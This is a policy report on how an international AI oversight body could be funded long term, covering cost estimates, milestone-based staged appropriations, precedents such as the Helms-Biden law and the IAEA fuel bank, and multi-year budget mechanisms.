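# Long-term funding for an international AI oversight body

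## What an international AI oversight body would do and what it would cost

An international AI oversight body is a proposed institution that would set standards for advanced AI, test or inspect AI systems, or verify that states and companies keep their agreements. It would focus mainly on frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Supporters usually cite precedents outside computing. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to nuclear sites to check that states are not diverting material to weapons, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does comparable work on chemical arsenals and factories. Both get most of their funding from yearly payments by their member states.

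No AI body of this kind existed in December 2026. Several governments and companies asked for one during the year, or for something close to it, but said very little about money. This matters because an inspectorate needs income for as long as there is something to inspect, and a founding grant normally lasts a few years.

### Where the proposals stand in December 2026

The most direct request came on 21 September 2026, when President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway released *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). The signatories want companies to accept mandatory testing before deploying a model and to give qualified outside evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask the member states of the United Nations to "explore creating an international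 institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross agreed capability thresholds. The text contains no budget, host country or rule for sharing costs.

Counts of the signatories differ because the call stayed open. Stubb's office counted 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch, including Ursula von der Leyen, who signed for the European Commission (*Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri*, 2026). A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. By 13 October more than 30 had signed, most of them European (Komaitis, *AI Governance Needs an Internet-Style Network, Not a Global Overseer*, 2026). The first group extended well beyond Europe, with signatories from Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

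Most of the larger AI powers did not sign. On 22 September Stanciuc listed the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as missing, though France joined within two days. At the UN General Assembly that same week, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI, as Aguirre (2026) noted in *Statement* for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. The absence of the United States and China matters most for a budget, since most frontier developers have their headquarters in one or the other. A body without those two states would lack their contributions and have no direct legal authority over the companies based there.

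Some of those companies are keener on international oversight than their governments. In May 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's vice president of global affairs, said that the company would support a global governance body led by the United States with China as a member, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, briefed the UN Security Council and called for common testing standards. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed a standards body that industry would fund.

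Two later texts brought in some of the absentees on softer terms. Nine states, including Britain, France and Japan, signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) on 9 November, together with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft but not Google or Meta. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models, a public repository for the non-sensitive results, and faster reporting of incidents. They created no new institution and pledged no money. On incident reporting, they agreed only to explore whether "a cooperation mechanism would help". Three days later, Britain and Norway agreed to look for ways their separate initiatives could reinforce each other. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) creates no legal obligations and makes all cooperation subject to "available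 resources".

Britain's own initiative is the "Manchester Compact", which Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 group of large economies to agree during the British presidency in 2027. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails: humans can tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage those risks; and the public can be confident that AI serves good ends. Burnham has offered other countries the expertise of the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, but has not proposed a new organisation to do the checking. For a small start, this contribution in kind might be worth more than cash, but British taxpayers would pay for it and a British government could withdraw it.

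Komaitis agrees that testing should be mandatory but doubts the case for a central body. He argues that the internet grew safer through many specialised bodies with narrow jobs. After the Morris worm disrupted much of the network in 1988, for instance, incident-response teams multiplied in different countries and sectors, and from 1990 they shared information through a forum. On this view, governments should build up national and regional institutes and make their results comparable. The central budget would shrink to roughly that of a secretariat. Testing would still be expensive, because each participating country would pay for its own, and poorer countries would need help to take part at all.

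### Cost follows function

"International oversight" covers jobs that differ in cost by a factor of a thousand. A panel that writes reports needs money for a secretariat and travel, while a laboratory that trains its own AI models needs industrial-scale computing power. The literature review *International AI Institutions* sorts 49 proposals into seven institutional models: building scientific consensus, building political consensus, coordinating policy, enforcing standards, responding to emergencies, running joint research, and distributing the benefits of AI.

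Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, estimated the cost of a similar list of functions. He collected the recent annual budgets of 20 existing international organisations, grouped them by function, and used the range in each group to estimate the budget of an AI organisation doing the same kind of work.

| Function | Yearly cost in Curl's estimate | Points of comparison |
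|---|---|---|
| Scientific consensus | $5–50 million | The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) spends about $10 million |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | National AI institutes already do some of this informally |
| Standards enforcement | $50–500 million | The IAEA is the usual model |
| Managing systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | Existing bodies such as the World Health Organization could take part of the work |
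| Joint research | $1–10 billion | States spend about $3 billion a year on the International Space Station |
| Sharing benefits | $1–10 billion | Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines and other medical supplies, have multibillion-dollar budgets |

The three tasks in the September call (standards, verification, convening states) fall in the second and third rows, though convening could also fall in the fourth if it came to mean managing an emergency. The body the leaders described would therefore cost between $50 million and $500 million a year. That is far less than the most expensive proposals, some of which, Curl notes, call for more than $100 billion in total.

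A tenfold range is of limited use in setting a budget, and it is based on the costs of bodies that deal with other subjects. Curl corrects for some of the differences. The IPCC is cheap partly because scientists write its reports unpaid, once every five to seven years. AI changes too fast for that schedule, so an AI panel would have to publish more often and pay its experts. Far more organisations build AI than build nuclear weapons, so checking them all would cost more, but a body that looked only at the most capable models would have had about 40 well-resourced companies to watch in 2024. Curl also doubts that a lack of money is what prevents an enforcement body. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands dominate the supply chain for AI hardware, and he sees little reason for them to hand control to a multilateral organisation when they can write export controls themselves.

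The budgets of the two weapons inspectorates fall near opposite ends of the enforcement range. The IAEA's regular budget is several hundred million euros a year. The OPCW's is several times smaller, though still above Curl's floor. Neither budget covers only inspection. The IAEA, for example, also works on reactor safety and peaceful uses of nuclear technology. An AI inspectorate with a single task could therefore cost less than a similar agency with a broader remit. But it would have to compete with frontier developers for staff, which the IAEA and OPCW don't, and that could raise its costs.

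The British institute is the closest thing to a working example, but its yearly cost is unclear. Curl gave its budget as £100 million, about $132 million, compared with $10 million for the American institute of the time. Other accounts describe the same £100 million as initial funding. If it was meant to last several years, the yearly cost was well below Curl's figure, and the gap between the two institutes' budgets was narrower than these figures suggest. In November 2026, the Prime Minister's Office said the government's Budget had allocated another £500 million to frontier AI testing, AI-powered cyber defences and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of an earlier £200 million. The announcement does not divide the £500 million among those purposes, so it cannot be used to estimate the cost of an AI testing institute.

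### Set-up costs and running costs

Annual budgets don't distinguish one-time set-up costs from yearly running costs, and the difference matters a good deal for funding. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a memo from the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a much larger version of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing centre, which had about $10 million a year in mid-2025. The enlarged centre would cost $155–275 million to set up and $67–155 million a year to run. Before it reached full capacity, set-up would therefore cost roughly as much as two years of operation.

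Much of the set-up work is for security. Some tests need a model's weights, the numerical values that training produces. A testing centre that holds a frontier model's weights becomes a target for foreign intelligence services, because whoever steals the weights has the model. The memo therefore calls for a core facility that has no connection to outside networks and can withstand attack by a state. The facility would need only 128 to 512 advanced AI chips, whereas Meta used 16,000 chips to train one of its 2024 models. Without such a facility, according to the memo, the centre could not host model weights at acceptable risk, which would severely limit what it could evaluate.

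Staff and the machines they use make up most of the running costs. Under the plan, the centre would employ 80 to 150 technical staff, with pay and hiring rules different from normal civil service practice so that it can compete with AI companies for staff. Research and security operations would together make up at least 65 percent of all posts.

The two kinds of cost overlap, because the centre would start paying salaries well before its own equipment is ready. Under the timetable, it would borrow secure computing from US Department of Energy laboratories for the first six months while it began procuring its own. It would put hiring rules and agreements with other agencies in place over the next six months. Construction of the secure facility would start between months 12 and 18, and the centre would reach full capacity later. Any delay in construction would mean paying staff who cannot yet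 do all of their work.

These 2025 estimates are for a national centre, and an international one would differ in ways that are hard to price. It could save on construction by using secure sites that member states already own, but it would then depend on those states. It might also have to pay for more than one site if developers' home governments refused to let model weights leave their territory. If it inspected data centres as well as testing models, it would need travelling inspectors, which the American plan does not include.

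The estimates establish that the two parts of the budget need different kinds of funding. A one-off grant suits a building, but it suits a payroll only if someone has arranged funding to follow it.

### The ways of paying

Curl divides the income of international organisations into three types: mandatory assessments, which are stable but hard to get states to accept; voluntary contributions, which are flexible but give donors influence; and money the organisation earns, which rarely covers all its costs. He recommends that an AI organisation be able to perform its core functions without any voluntary contributions, because it will probably have to make decisions that upset some members. A finer division is useful if companies may be asked to pay as well as states.

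Start-up money is public funding for the body's creation and first years. In most countries, the legislature must grant it through an appropriation, which is legal permission to spend a stated sum for a stated purpose and period.

Permanent income can come from six sources:

- An assessed contribution is a payment that membership obliges a state to make, under a formula that may turn on national income, on trade or, at the International Maritime Organization, on the tonnage of a state's merchant fleet.
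- A voluntary contribution is a payment that a state, company or foundation chooses to make and can stop, and donors often earmark it, which means restricting it to a purpose they have picked.
- A user fee is a charge for a particular service, such as the review of one model.
- A levy is a compulsory charge on a whole class of firms, whether or not they use any service.
- An agreed industry contribution is a payment that companies commit themselves to by contract or joint pledge, without a law that compels them.
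- An endowment is invested capital of which the body spends only the return, or a small share each year.

Most organisations combine several of these. They also keep a reserve to cover spending when income falls short. A reserve matters more for a young body than for one whose funders have paid reliably for decades.

### An illustrative body

Comparing these sources is easier with a single budget to test them against. The body described here is invented, and no government or company has proposed it. Its figures are round numbers chosen to fall within the published estimates.

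| Period | Main work | Running cost per year | Equipment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–2 | Recruiting staff, drafting standards, planning a secure test facility | $40 million | None | $80 million |
| Years 3–5 | Building and equipping the facility, first model reviews and inspections | $100 million | $150 million | $450 million |
| Year 6 onward | Full programme of testing and inspection | $150 million | No separate sum | $150 million each year |

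The start-up money for the first five years totals $530 million: $40 million a year for two years, $100 million a year for three years, and $150 million for equipment.

In its first two years the body would cost less than the bottom of Curl's range for standards enforcement, which is reasonable while it is writing standards and not yet carrying out inspections. The later running costs of $100 million and $150 million both fall within the American estimate for a national testing centre, with $150 million close to the top. The equipment budget is slightly below the low end of that estimate's set-up figure, so the facility would have to be lean or use some borrowed space. On Curl's scale of $50–500 million, $150 million a year would pay for a testing laboratory with a small inspectorate. If member states wanted inspectors stationed at data centres on several continents, the cost would probably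 be closer to the IAEA's.

In the invented budget, total spending, including equipment, averages $150 million a year in years 3 to 5, and the body costs the same amount each year from year 6. Spending does not fall when construction ends because a larger staff replaces the building work, and a real budget would probably follow the same pattern. Permanent income would therefore have to reach $150 million in the first year after the start-up money ran out. If it came a year late, the founders would have to find another $150 million, which would add 28 percent to their original commitment.

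The figures also don't account for inflation, which at 3 percent a year would raise a cost of $150 million in year 1 to about $174 million by year 6. They don't include a separate sum for replacing equipment either, although AI chips become outdated quickly. If the original $150 million of equipment lasted five years, the body would have to set aside $30 million a year to replace it, a fifth of its permanent budget.

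## Releasing public money in stages against milestones

The founders of the invented body would have to commit $530 million before they knew whether its inspection methods worked. A legislature can limit that risk by paying in instalments, or tranches, and releasing each one after the first only once someone certifies a milestone, which is a result the legislature defined in advance. The US Congress and a private donor have both put such conditions on money for international organisations, with mixed results.

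### How a staged appropriation works

The legislature first fixes the total, so that the body and its contractors know the most they can expect. It then divides the total by stage of work. For the invented body, the obvious place to divide it is the end of year 2, when $80 million of recruitment and drafting ends and $450 million of building, model reviews and inspections begins. Splitting the $80 million further would achieve little, because most of it would go on salaries. The $450 million could sensibly be split again before the body orders its $150 million of equipment, because AI chips lose value quickly.

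Each later tranche then needs a milestone that specifies a result, a way of measuring it, a pass mark and a date. For example, a milestone could require inspectors to find at least nine of ten staged violations at a test site by month 18, which an outsider could check. A requirement to "make progress on inspection methods" would be too vague to use because it specifies none of the four.

The legislature also has to name who certifies that milestones have been met. A minister is accountable to voters but has diplomatic relations to protect. A national audit office is more independent and can verify spending or hiring, though it would need technical help to judge a test of an AI model. The law needs to set a deadline for the certifier's decision and specify what happens if it is missed, so that the certifier can't block the money by doing nothing.

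The last decision is what to do when the body misses a milestone. If the body is late but on course, the legislature should delay the next payment, provided the previous tranche holds enough to keep paying staff. If the body has partly succeeded, the legislature should reduce the payment. For example, if remote monitoring works and on-site inspection does not, it can fund the monitoring alone. If the method has failed, the legislature should close the body, which also costs money because the body will owe severance pay and must destroy or return any model weights it holds. The legislature could set aside $10 million for this in the first tranche, equal to three months of the invented body's early running costs. Even if the body meets every milestone, a later legislature may still cancel the remaining money, a step known as rescission.

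Milestones also differ in how far the body controls them. It can hire staff or test an inspection method on its own, but it cannot make a parliament ratify a treaty or another state pay its share. A condition about ratifications or other states' payments can still be useful because it puts pressure on the governments that control the result. But it is a poor measure of the body's own work, and missing it is a better reason for delaying money than for closing the body.

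### Belfield's five phases as milestones

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a five-phase path to an International AI Agency modelled on the IAEA. The phases are activities, so a legislature would have to add tests for releasing money. The milestones below are examples of such tests, with invented numbers.

| Phase in Belfield's plan | Illustrative milestone | Who controls the result |
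|---|---|---|
| 1. National AI institutes run the first evaluations of a new generation of frontier models | Two teams working separately test the same three models and agree on at least 90% of the ratings | Mostly the testers, if developers give access |
| 2. The institutes build a network to share data and test together | Institutes in five countries complete a joint test and exchange full results over a secure system within 30 days | The institutes and their governments |
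| 3. States develop common safeguards through the AI summits | The body publishes a standard with numerical risk thresholds and a test for each; separately, ten states adopt it | The body for publication, states for adoption |
| 4. Monitoring of compliance begins, with trials of remote monitoring | Remote monitoring at a volunteer's data centre detects nine of ten staged violations, with no more than one false alarm a month | The body and one willing company |
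| 5. Auditors trial inspections of data centres | At three sites in two countries, inspectors find nine of ten chips that outsiders have tampered with, and operators report no loss of trade secrets | The body, companies and host governments |

Belfield expected the first phase to take place in 2025 and to cover models such as GPT-5 and Claude 4. Developers have since replaced those models, which shows the risk of naming products in a law. A milestone that referred to "the three most capable models released in the past year" would not go out of date.

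The fifth phase needs the most caution. Belfield calls inspections a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA agreed its model inspection agreement only in the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding. If a legislature demanded binding inspection rights by year 5, the body would probably miss the milestone. A trial at sites whose owners have consented is more realistic. The condition about trade secrets reflects another of Belfield's examples. In the 1990s, the American pharmaceutical industry lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention because it feared losing trade secrets. Belfield therefore suggests that inspectors might look only at randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with the remote monitoring.

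Proposals differ even on the order of the phases. Belfield puts remote monitoring before physical inspection. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a far stricter regime, also built up in stages. They expect inspectors to need continuing physical access to chips at the start, until engineers have developed tamper-resistant monitoring on the chips themselves. If they are right, a law that held back inspection money until remote monitoring worked would withhold it when inspectors needed it.

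### What staging saves

Suppose there is a 40 percent chance that the invented body's first two years show its method to be unworkable. Founders who committed everything at the outset would spend $530 million by the end of year 5. Founders who staged the money would spend the first $80 million for certain and the other $450 million only if the method worked:

80 + 0.6 × 450 = $350 million

Waiting for a decision reduces the average saving of $180 million. If the certifier takes six months after phase 1 ends, the body must keep paying its staff at $40 million a year, which cuts the saving by $20 million to $160 million. Some of those staff will leave for AI companies while their jobs are in doubt. If the vacancies delay the next phase by another six months, at $100 million a year, the delay costs $50 million in the 60 percent of cases where the work goes ahead. That is $30 million on average,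 which reduces the saving to $130 million.

So staging is worthwhile even if failure is fairly unlikely. If we count only the $20 million gap, staging pays for itself once the chance of failure passes 4.4 percent (20 divided by 450). If we also count the lost staff, the threshold is 14 percent.

Two assumptions inflate the estimated saving. One is that founders who commit all the money at the start will keep spending it after the evidence becomes unfavourable. A competent board might stop without being forced to. If it did so half the time, the saving would fall to $90 million before subtracting the costs of waiting and $40 million afterwards.

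The other assumption is that the milestone correctly shows whether a method works. With only ten staged violations, a method that detects 90 percent of violations in the long run would still miss a nine-out-of-ten pass mark about one time in four, and a method that detects only 70 percent would pass about one time in seven. If the certifier wrongly rejected a quarter of workable methods, expected spending would drop further, to about $283 million, but there would be a 15 percent chance that the founders had closed a body that worked. Staging more violations or allowing a second attempt would reduce both errors.

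The legislature can avoid most of the gap by holding the review in month 18 instead of month 24. The certifier would then have six months to decide while the first tranche still covered salaries, but the body would have a quarter less time to produce its evidence.

### The Helms-Biden law

In 1999 the United States was close to losing its vote in the United Nations General Assembly, the penalty for a member whose unpaid contributions reach two years' dues. Senators Jesse Helms, a Republican, and Joseph Biden, a Democrat, negotiated a law that tied payment to reforms. President Clinton signed it on 29 November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *State Department and Related Agencies FY2000 Appropriations*. The law covered $926 million: $819 million in new payments and $107 million that the UN owed the United States for peacekeeping and could now set against the American debt.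 The Secretary of State had to certify that the UN had met the conditions for each tranche. *U.N. System Funding* (Bite, 2001), a briefing for Congress, lists those conditions.

| Tranche | Main conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | The UN had not taxed Americans, created a standing army, charged interest on US arrears or taken control of US national parks | The United States paid in December 1999 and kept its vote |
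| $582 million, including the $107 million credit | A US share of no more than 22% of the UN's regular budget and 25% of its peacekeeping budget | The UN cut the shares to 22% and about 28%; Congress relaxed the peacekeeping condition in October 2001 |
| $244 million | Lower ceilings on contributions, budget limits, programme evaluation and independent inspectors general, with several conditions aimed at UN agencies | Congress amended the conditions in September 2002, and the money had gone out by August 2003 |

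The conditions on the $582 million produced the largest concessions. In December 2000, the General Assembly agreed to lower the ceiling on any member's share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent. Helms told the Senate that this was the first cut in the American share for more than 28 years, and that the changes to both budgets would eventually save American taxpayers at least $170 million a year (Congressional Record, 2001). Other states had to make up the difference, but many had already set their 2001 budgets. The deal was secure only after Ted Turner, the founder of CNN, offered about $34 million of his own money to cover the first year's shortfall.

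The peacekeeping target was harder to meet. The UN came within about three percentage points of it, but under the law it had still missed the milestone, so the United States withheld the whole $582 million. The Senate voted 99–0 in February 2001 to change the target. *House Approves $582 Million Back Dues Payment to U.N* (Dannheisser, 2001) reported that the House waited until after the terrorist attacks of 11 September, then passed the bill by voice vote after about ten minutes of discussion. America's need for allies provided the final push, and President Bush signed the bill on 5 October, more than nine months after the UN's concession.

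The last tranche took longer still. Congress had attached conditions for several organisations to one sum of money. Bite's updated *U.N. System Funding* (2002) explains that *Public Law 107-228* (2002) then allowed the State Department to pay each organisation that had met its own conditions, and to pay those with no conditions at once. By August 2003 the UN had received credit for $712 million and other organisations had received $214 million, which together made up the full $926 million (Congressional Research Service, 2003).

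Meanwhile, other countries bore part of the cost. Sue Lautze of Tufts University wrote in the Humanitarian Practice Network's *US Arrears to the UN* that the arrears had left the UN unable to reimburse states that had sent troops to its missions, including the one in the former Yugoslavia. The United States also ran up new debts while paying old ones. A separate 1994 law capped its peacekeeping payments at 25 percent, below the rate it had just negotiated, and Secretary of State Colin Powell warned that the difference would reach about $77 million in one year. Congress raised the cap temporarily in 2002. According to CBS News, the UN calculated that about $500 million would remain unpaid even after the United States paid the full $926 million.

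Lautze also argued that the conditions reflected American concerns and did little for the UN's performance. Biden defended the law by telling the Senate he could remember nobody else who had extracted a single penny of back dues from Congress. Both points are sound. The law probably did produce money that would not otherwise have come, but its clearest achievement was to move costs from one member to the others, which gave the UN no extra income. The UN also had other members' contributions while it waited, whereas a new AI body waiting for its second tranche might have no other income.

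### The IAEA fuel bank

A private donor set the conditions in the other precedent. In September 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, offered the IAEA $50 million towards a reserve of low-enriched uranium, the basic ingredient of reactor fuel. Countries that lost their normal supply could buy from the reserve, so they would have less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for weapons. The investor Warren Buffett backed the offer. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *International Fuel Bank*, the IAEA had to approve the reserve within two years, and one or more member states had to contribute another $100 million in money or uranium in the same period. The IAEA and its members would decide everything else, including the location.

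Sam Nunn, the former senator who led the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), first suggested a one-for-one match, but Buffett proposed two for one because he wanted governments to do more than express support, according to NTI's *The IAEA LEU Bank* (2017). That history gives December 2007 as the date of the American pledge of $50 million, but its timeline lists the commitment a year later, at $49.54 million. Norway, the United Arab Emirates and the European Union followed. Kuwait's $10 million took the match past $100 million in March 2009, and NTI's *NTI/IAEA Fuel Bank Hits $100 Million Milestone* lists 31 contributing states, including the EU's members.

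By then the deadline had passed. Buffett granted three one-year extensions because the organisation's staff could show him progress. He only had to agree to each one, whereas Congress had needed eight months to change one number in the Helms-Biden law. Without a deadline, though, governments would have felt no pressure to act, and the early donors' money could have sat idle indefinitely.

Approval by the IAEA's board took another 21 months. Some member states feared that the bank would weaken their right to enrich uranium themselves, and the secretariat had to assure them in writing that it would not. The board approved the plan on 3 December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions and one absence. That vote met the last of the donor's conditions, so nobody had to hurry after that to secure the gift. Kazakhstan offered a site in 2011 but did not sign the host agreement until August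 2015. *Fully Stocked and Operational* (Jawerth) reports that the last of the uranium arrived in December 2019, nine years after the vote. If the donor had held back part of the $50 million until the host agreement or the first delivery, there would have been some pressure to move faster during those years.

The fuel bank covered its running costs by collecting the money in advance. Jawerth puts the initial pledges at $150 million, enough for set-up and estimated operations until 2036, and the IAEA says that the bank has no effect on its regular budget. According to the IAEA, its Director General expected in 2015 that the money would cover the first ten years of operation, but later estimates were at least twenty years. The longer estimate looks more reliable, because the agency eventually told the United States that it did not expect to need the whole American gift. The United States moved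 about $10 million to other IAEA work, including cancer treatment (ANS Nuclear Cafe's *NNSA reallocates $10 million toward peaceful uses of nuclear technology* (2022)).

The fuel bank could be paid for in advance because uranium costs little to store. Kazakhstan hosts the bank at an existing nuclear plant as a contribution in kind. NucNet reported that any country drawing on the reserve pays the market price, and the IAEA uses the proceeds to replenish the stock. An AI inspectorate would have to keep paying staff. The $150 million that pays for the fuel bank and its operation into the 2030s would fund the hypothetical body for one year at its permanent rate.

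### Where milestones go wrong

Vague conditions cause trouble for both funder and recipient. For 2026 Congress has held back 10 percent of US funds for certain UN entities until the Secretary of State reports that they are taking steps such as making audits more available and combating anti-Israel bias. Anyone can count published audits, but people will disagree about whether an agency is combating bias. The State Department's inspector general found in January 2026 that the responsible bureau had "struggled to identify practical performance indicators" for UN management reform, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The United States and United Nations Reform* (2026). For 1994 Congress set a clearer condition, withholding 10 percent of the regular US contribution until the UN appointed an independent inspector general. The General Assembly created the office in July of that year.

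A precise milestone is easier to check but may also be easier to game. A body under pressure to find nine violations in ten will be tempted to stage obvious ones, or to choose a data centre with unusually good records. Outsiders should therefore design the violations and keep them secret until the test. The body could also meet a hiring target by filling posts with people who lack the skills. Legislators can game milestones too, by setting conditions that take no effort to meet. Waller, in *Finances*, called the requirements for the first Helms-Biden payment "fairly innocuous", and the UN could meet those about armies and national parks without reforming anything. Those conditions let Congress pay in time for the United States to keep its vote.

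The certifier in that case, Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, was hardly neutral, since she belonged to an administration that wanted to pay. In January 2001, the month that administration left office, she waived two conditions, as the law allowed. *Payment of U.S. Arrears to the United Nations* (2000) notes that the first certification was not publicly available, so outsiders could not check her reasoning. A hostile government can use the same power to withhold money. The current administration has withdrawn from more than 30 UN entities, and it also decides whether others have earned the withheld 10 percent. An AI body would do better with a certifier who is outside any foreign ministry and must publish the reasons for each decision.

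The greatest danger for an inspectorate is that a payer will add conditions because it dislikes what the body has done. In May 2001 the United States lost its seat on the UN Commission on Human Rights. Within days the House voted 252–165 to withhold the final $244 million until the country regained its seat (CBS News, *House Votes To Hold Back U.N. Dues*). Bite's *United Nations Commission on Human Rights (UNCHR)* describes the House vote as a response to the UN members' decision. The original law had no such condition, and the UN's administrators could not control how member states voted. The United States won a seat again in April 2002, before Congress settled the final terms, so it never had to carry out the threat.

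An AI body could be treated the same way if it reported that a company in a paying country had broken the rules. It might also soften a report in advance to avoid this. Curl cites observers who thought the World Health Organization was slow to declare the coronavirus an emergency because it feared losing China's voluntary contributions. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that financial leverage works when a government has a specific objective and negotiates for it, and wants Congress to repeat the Helms-Biden approach. The 1999 law supports that argument for budget shares and management, but not for making money depend on what inspectors conclude. A start-up law could prevent that by fixing all its milestones before the first model review and barring any condition that refers to the content of a finding. The certifier could still refuse a tranche if inspectors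 had failed to detect planted violations.

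## Whether later phases can run without a new appropriation

The hypothetical body needs $450 million for years 3 to 5, and its founders would rather secure it in one vote than two. That is possible, but "no new appropriation" can mean any of four arrangements with very different risks. First, a legislature can grant the whole sum at the start and hold part of it back. Second, it can grant money now for later years. Third, a government can move money out of an existing account, or lend staff and computing power. Fourth, a standing law can let an agency spend its income as it arrives. The United States has used all four, and in 2025 and 2026 it took back money under at least three of them, with cash that the Treasury had already paid out proving the safest.

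### Four ways to avoid a second vote

Under US budget law, Congress appropriates money, an agency obligates it by signing a contract or grant agreement that binds the government to pay, and the Treasury pays the cash later. Under an ordinary one-year appropriation, the agency must obligate the money by 30 September, when the fiscal year ends, and any money not obligated by then expires. The agency then has five more years to pay the bills for what it did obligate.

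Congress can remove the deadline by making money available "until expended", which means it lasts until the agency spends it or Congress cancels it. This no-year money suits a tranche that depends on a milestone, because the body can reach the milestone late without losing the funding. Congress has long funded embassy construction and diplomatic security on multi-year or no-year terms, as the Congressional Research Service's *Department of State, Foreign Operations, and Related Programs* (2025) explains, and the two accounts received $5.77 billion for 2025.

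An advance appropriation is money in this year's law that an agency cannot use until a later fiscal year. For decades, Congress used advance appropriations to fund the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, which supported American public radio and television. By March 2025, Congress had granted the corporation $535 million for fiscal year 2026 and the same amount for 2027. Legislators intended the two-year lead to protect broadcasters from yearly political fights. An advance appropriation covers only the years the law names, so the AI body would need one for each of years 3, 4 and 5.

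Transfer authority lets officials move money that Congress granted for something else. The 2026 spending law allows the Secretary of State to move up to $466.5 million from a foreign aid account into the account that pays dues to international organisations. The Secretary must first report that the money supports reform and serves the national interest, according to USGLC's *Congress Reaches Agreement on FY26 International Affairs Spending* (2026). Because this authority is in a one-year law, Congress has to renew it. Transfers also add no new money, and Congress had just cut the aid account by 21 percent.

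A US agency can also lend an employee to an international organisation for up to five years, and the president can approve three more in special circumstances. That would cover the invented body's whole second phase. But the home agency normally keeps paying the salary out of its yearly budget, so a budget cut could end the loan, and borrowed computing time carries the same risk.

Two kinds of income need no yearly vote. Offsetting collections go straight into the account that pays for the work, and the law lets the agency spend them. The State Department's main operating account gained $1.23 billion of spending authority this way in 2025, mostly from other federal agencies, according to the White House's *Department of State and Other International Programs*. Other fees go into a separate fund and need an appropriation, but Congress can pass a permanent one. Under a permanent appropriation,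 the department received $49 million in 2025 from a fee on employers who sponsor certain foreign workers. Both arrangements last until Congress changes the law.

An agency that collects fees cannot always spend them freely. Passport and visa charges brought in $5.84 billion in 2025, but the White House had to ask Congress for permission to use $533 million from that account in 2027.

### Multi-year budgets in Britain and the European Union

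British ministers can promise money for longer than one year, but Parliament still votes it annually. The Treasury's June 2025 spending review set day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and investment budgets up to 2029–30. Governments can change such plans. In February 2025, for example, ministers announced that they would cut overseas aid from 0.5 to 0.3 percent of national income by 2027 to pay for defence. If the AI body opened in 2027, most of its second phase would also fall after the current day-to-day budgets, which cover salaries, had ended.

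The EU's seven-year budget is harder to reverse. National governments must agree unanimously on its spending ceilings, the European Parliament must consent, and yearly budgets must stay within those ceilings. The EU can commit money to a programme in one year and pay it out over several. If governments don't agree on the next seven-year budget in time, the final year's ceilings continue to apply. The United States has no equivalent rule, and a dispute over the 2026 budget closed much of its government for 43 days.

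Even so, governments can cut individual programmes under a ceiling. The current EU budget runs from 2021 to 2027. When governments revised it in 2024 to help Ukraine, they took €2.1 billion from the research programme Horizon Europe. EU money for an AI body's second phase would come under the next budget, which starts in 2028.

### The Millennium Challenge Corporation

The Millennium Challenge Corporation, a US aid agency, has come closest to running staged programmes with all the money in place. Congress created it in 2004 to make large grants to poor countries with comparatively good governments. Its planners envisaged $5 billion a year, but Congress has usually provided about $900 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2019). To qualify, a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators from outside organisations and meet separate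 tests on personal freedom and on corruption or accountability.

The chosen country proposes projects to MCC's board. If the board approves, the two sides sign a compact, a five-year grant agreement generally worth $100 million to $700 million. Preparation then usually takes years, during which the board can drop the country if its government deteriorates. The five years begin when the compact enters into force. MCC pays in instalments as the work advances and the partner meets the agreed conditions.

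The Millennium Challenge Corporation's (MCC) appropriations do not expire, and the agency obligates the full cost of a programme in advance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation* (2026). A country halfway through building a power line therefore does not have to wait for next year's vote in Congress. In practice, MCC obligates most of the money after signing a compact with the country. MCC's *Programmatic Updates* lists only $51 million obligated by September 2025 for Timor-Leste, whose $420 million compact was signed in 2022 but had not yet started. For Lesotho, whose compact was in force, MCC had obligated all $300 million.

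This arrangement worked for two decades. MCC counts 34 completed compacts, with total spending of $11.4 billion. It also stopped programmes when governments fell short, as it did in Niger after a military coup. Stopping a programme can be difficult. *MCC Compact and Threshold Programs* (2025), from the USAID Office of Inspector General, notes that when MCC ended its Madagascar compact in 2009, it failed to recover $490,000 and lost track of assets worth more than $102,000.

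On 20 January 2025 President Trump ordered a review of all foreign aid, and MCC paused funding for every programme, including 13 already under way. In April the Department of Government Efficiency, the administration's cost-cutting team, decided to close the agency, according to The Kathmandu Post's *US pulls MCC Nepal compact back from the brink* (2025). In July the review spared MCC but recommended ending programmes in progress worth more than $1 billion, of which the agency had spent about $60 million. In August the board voted to end or stop developing seven compacts and five smaller programmes.

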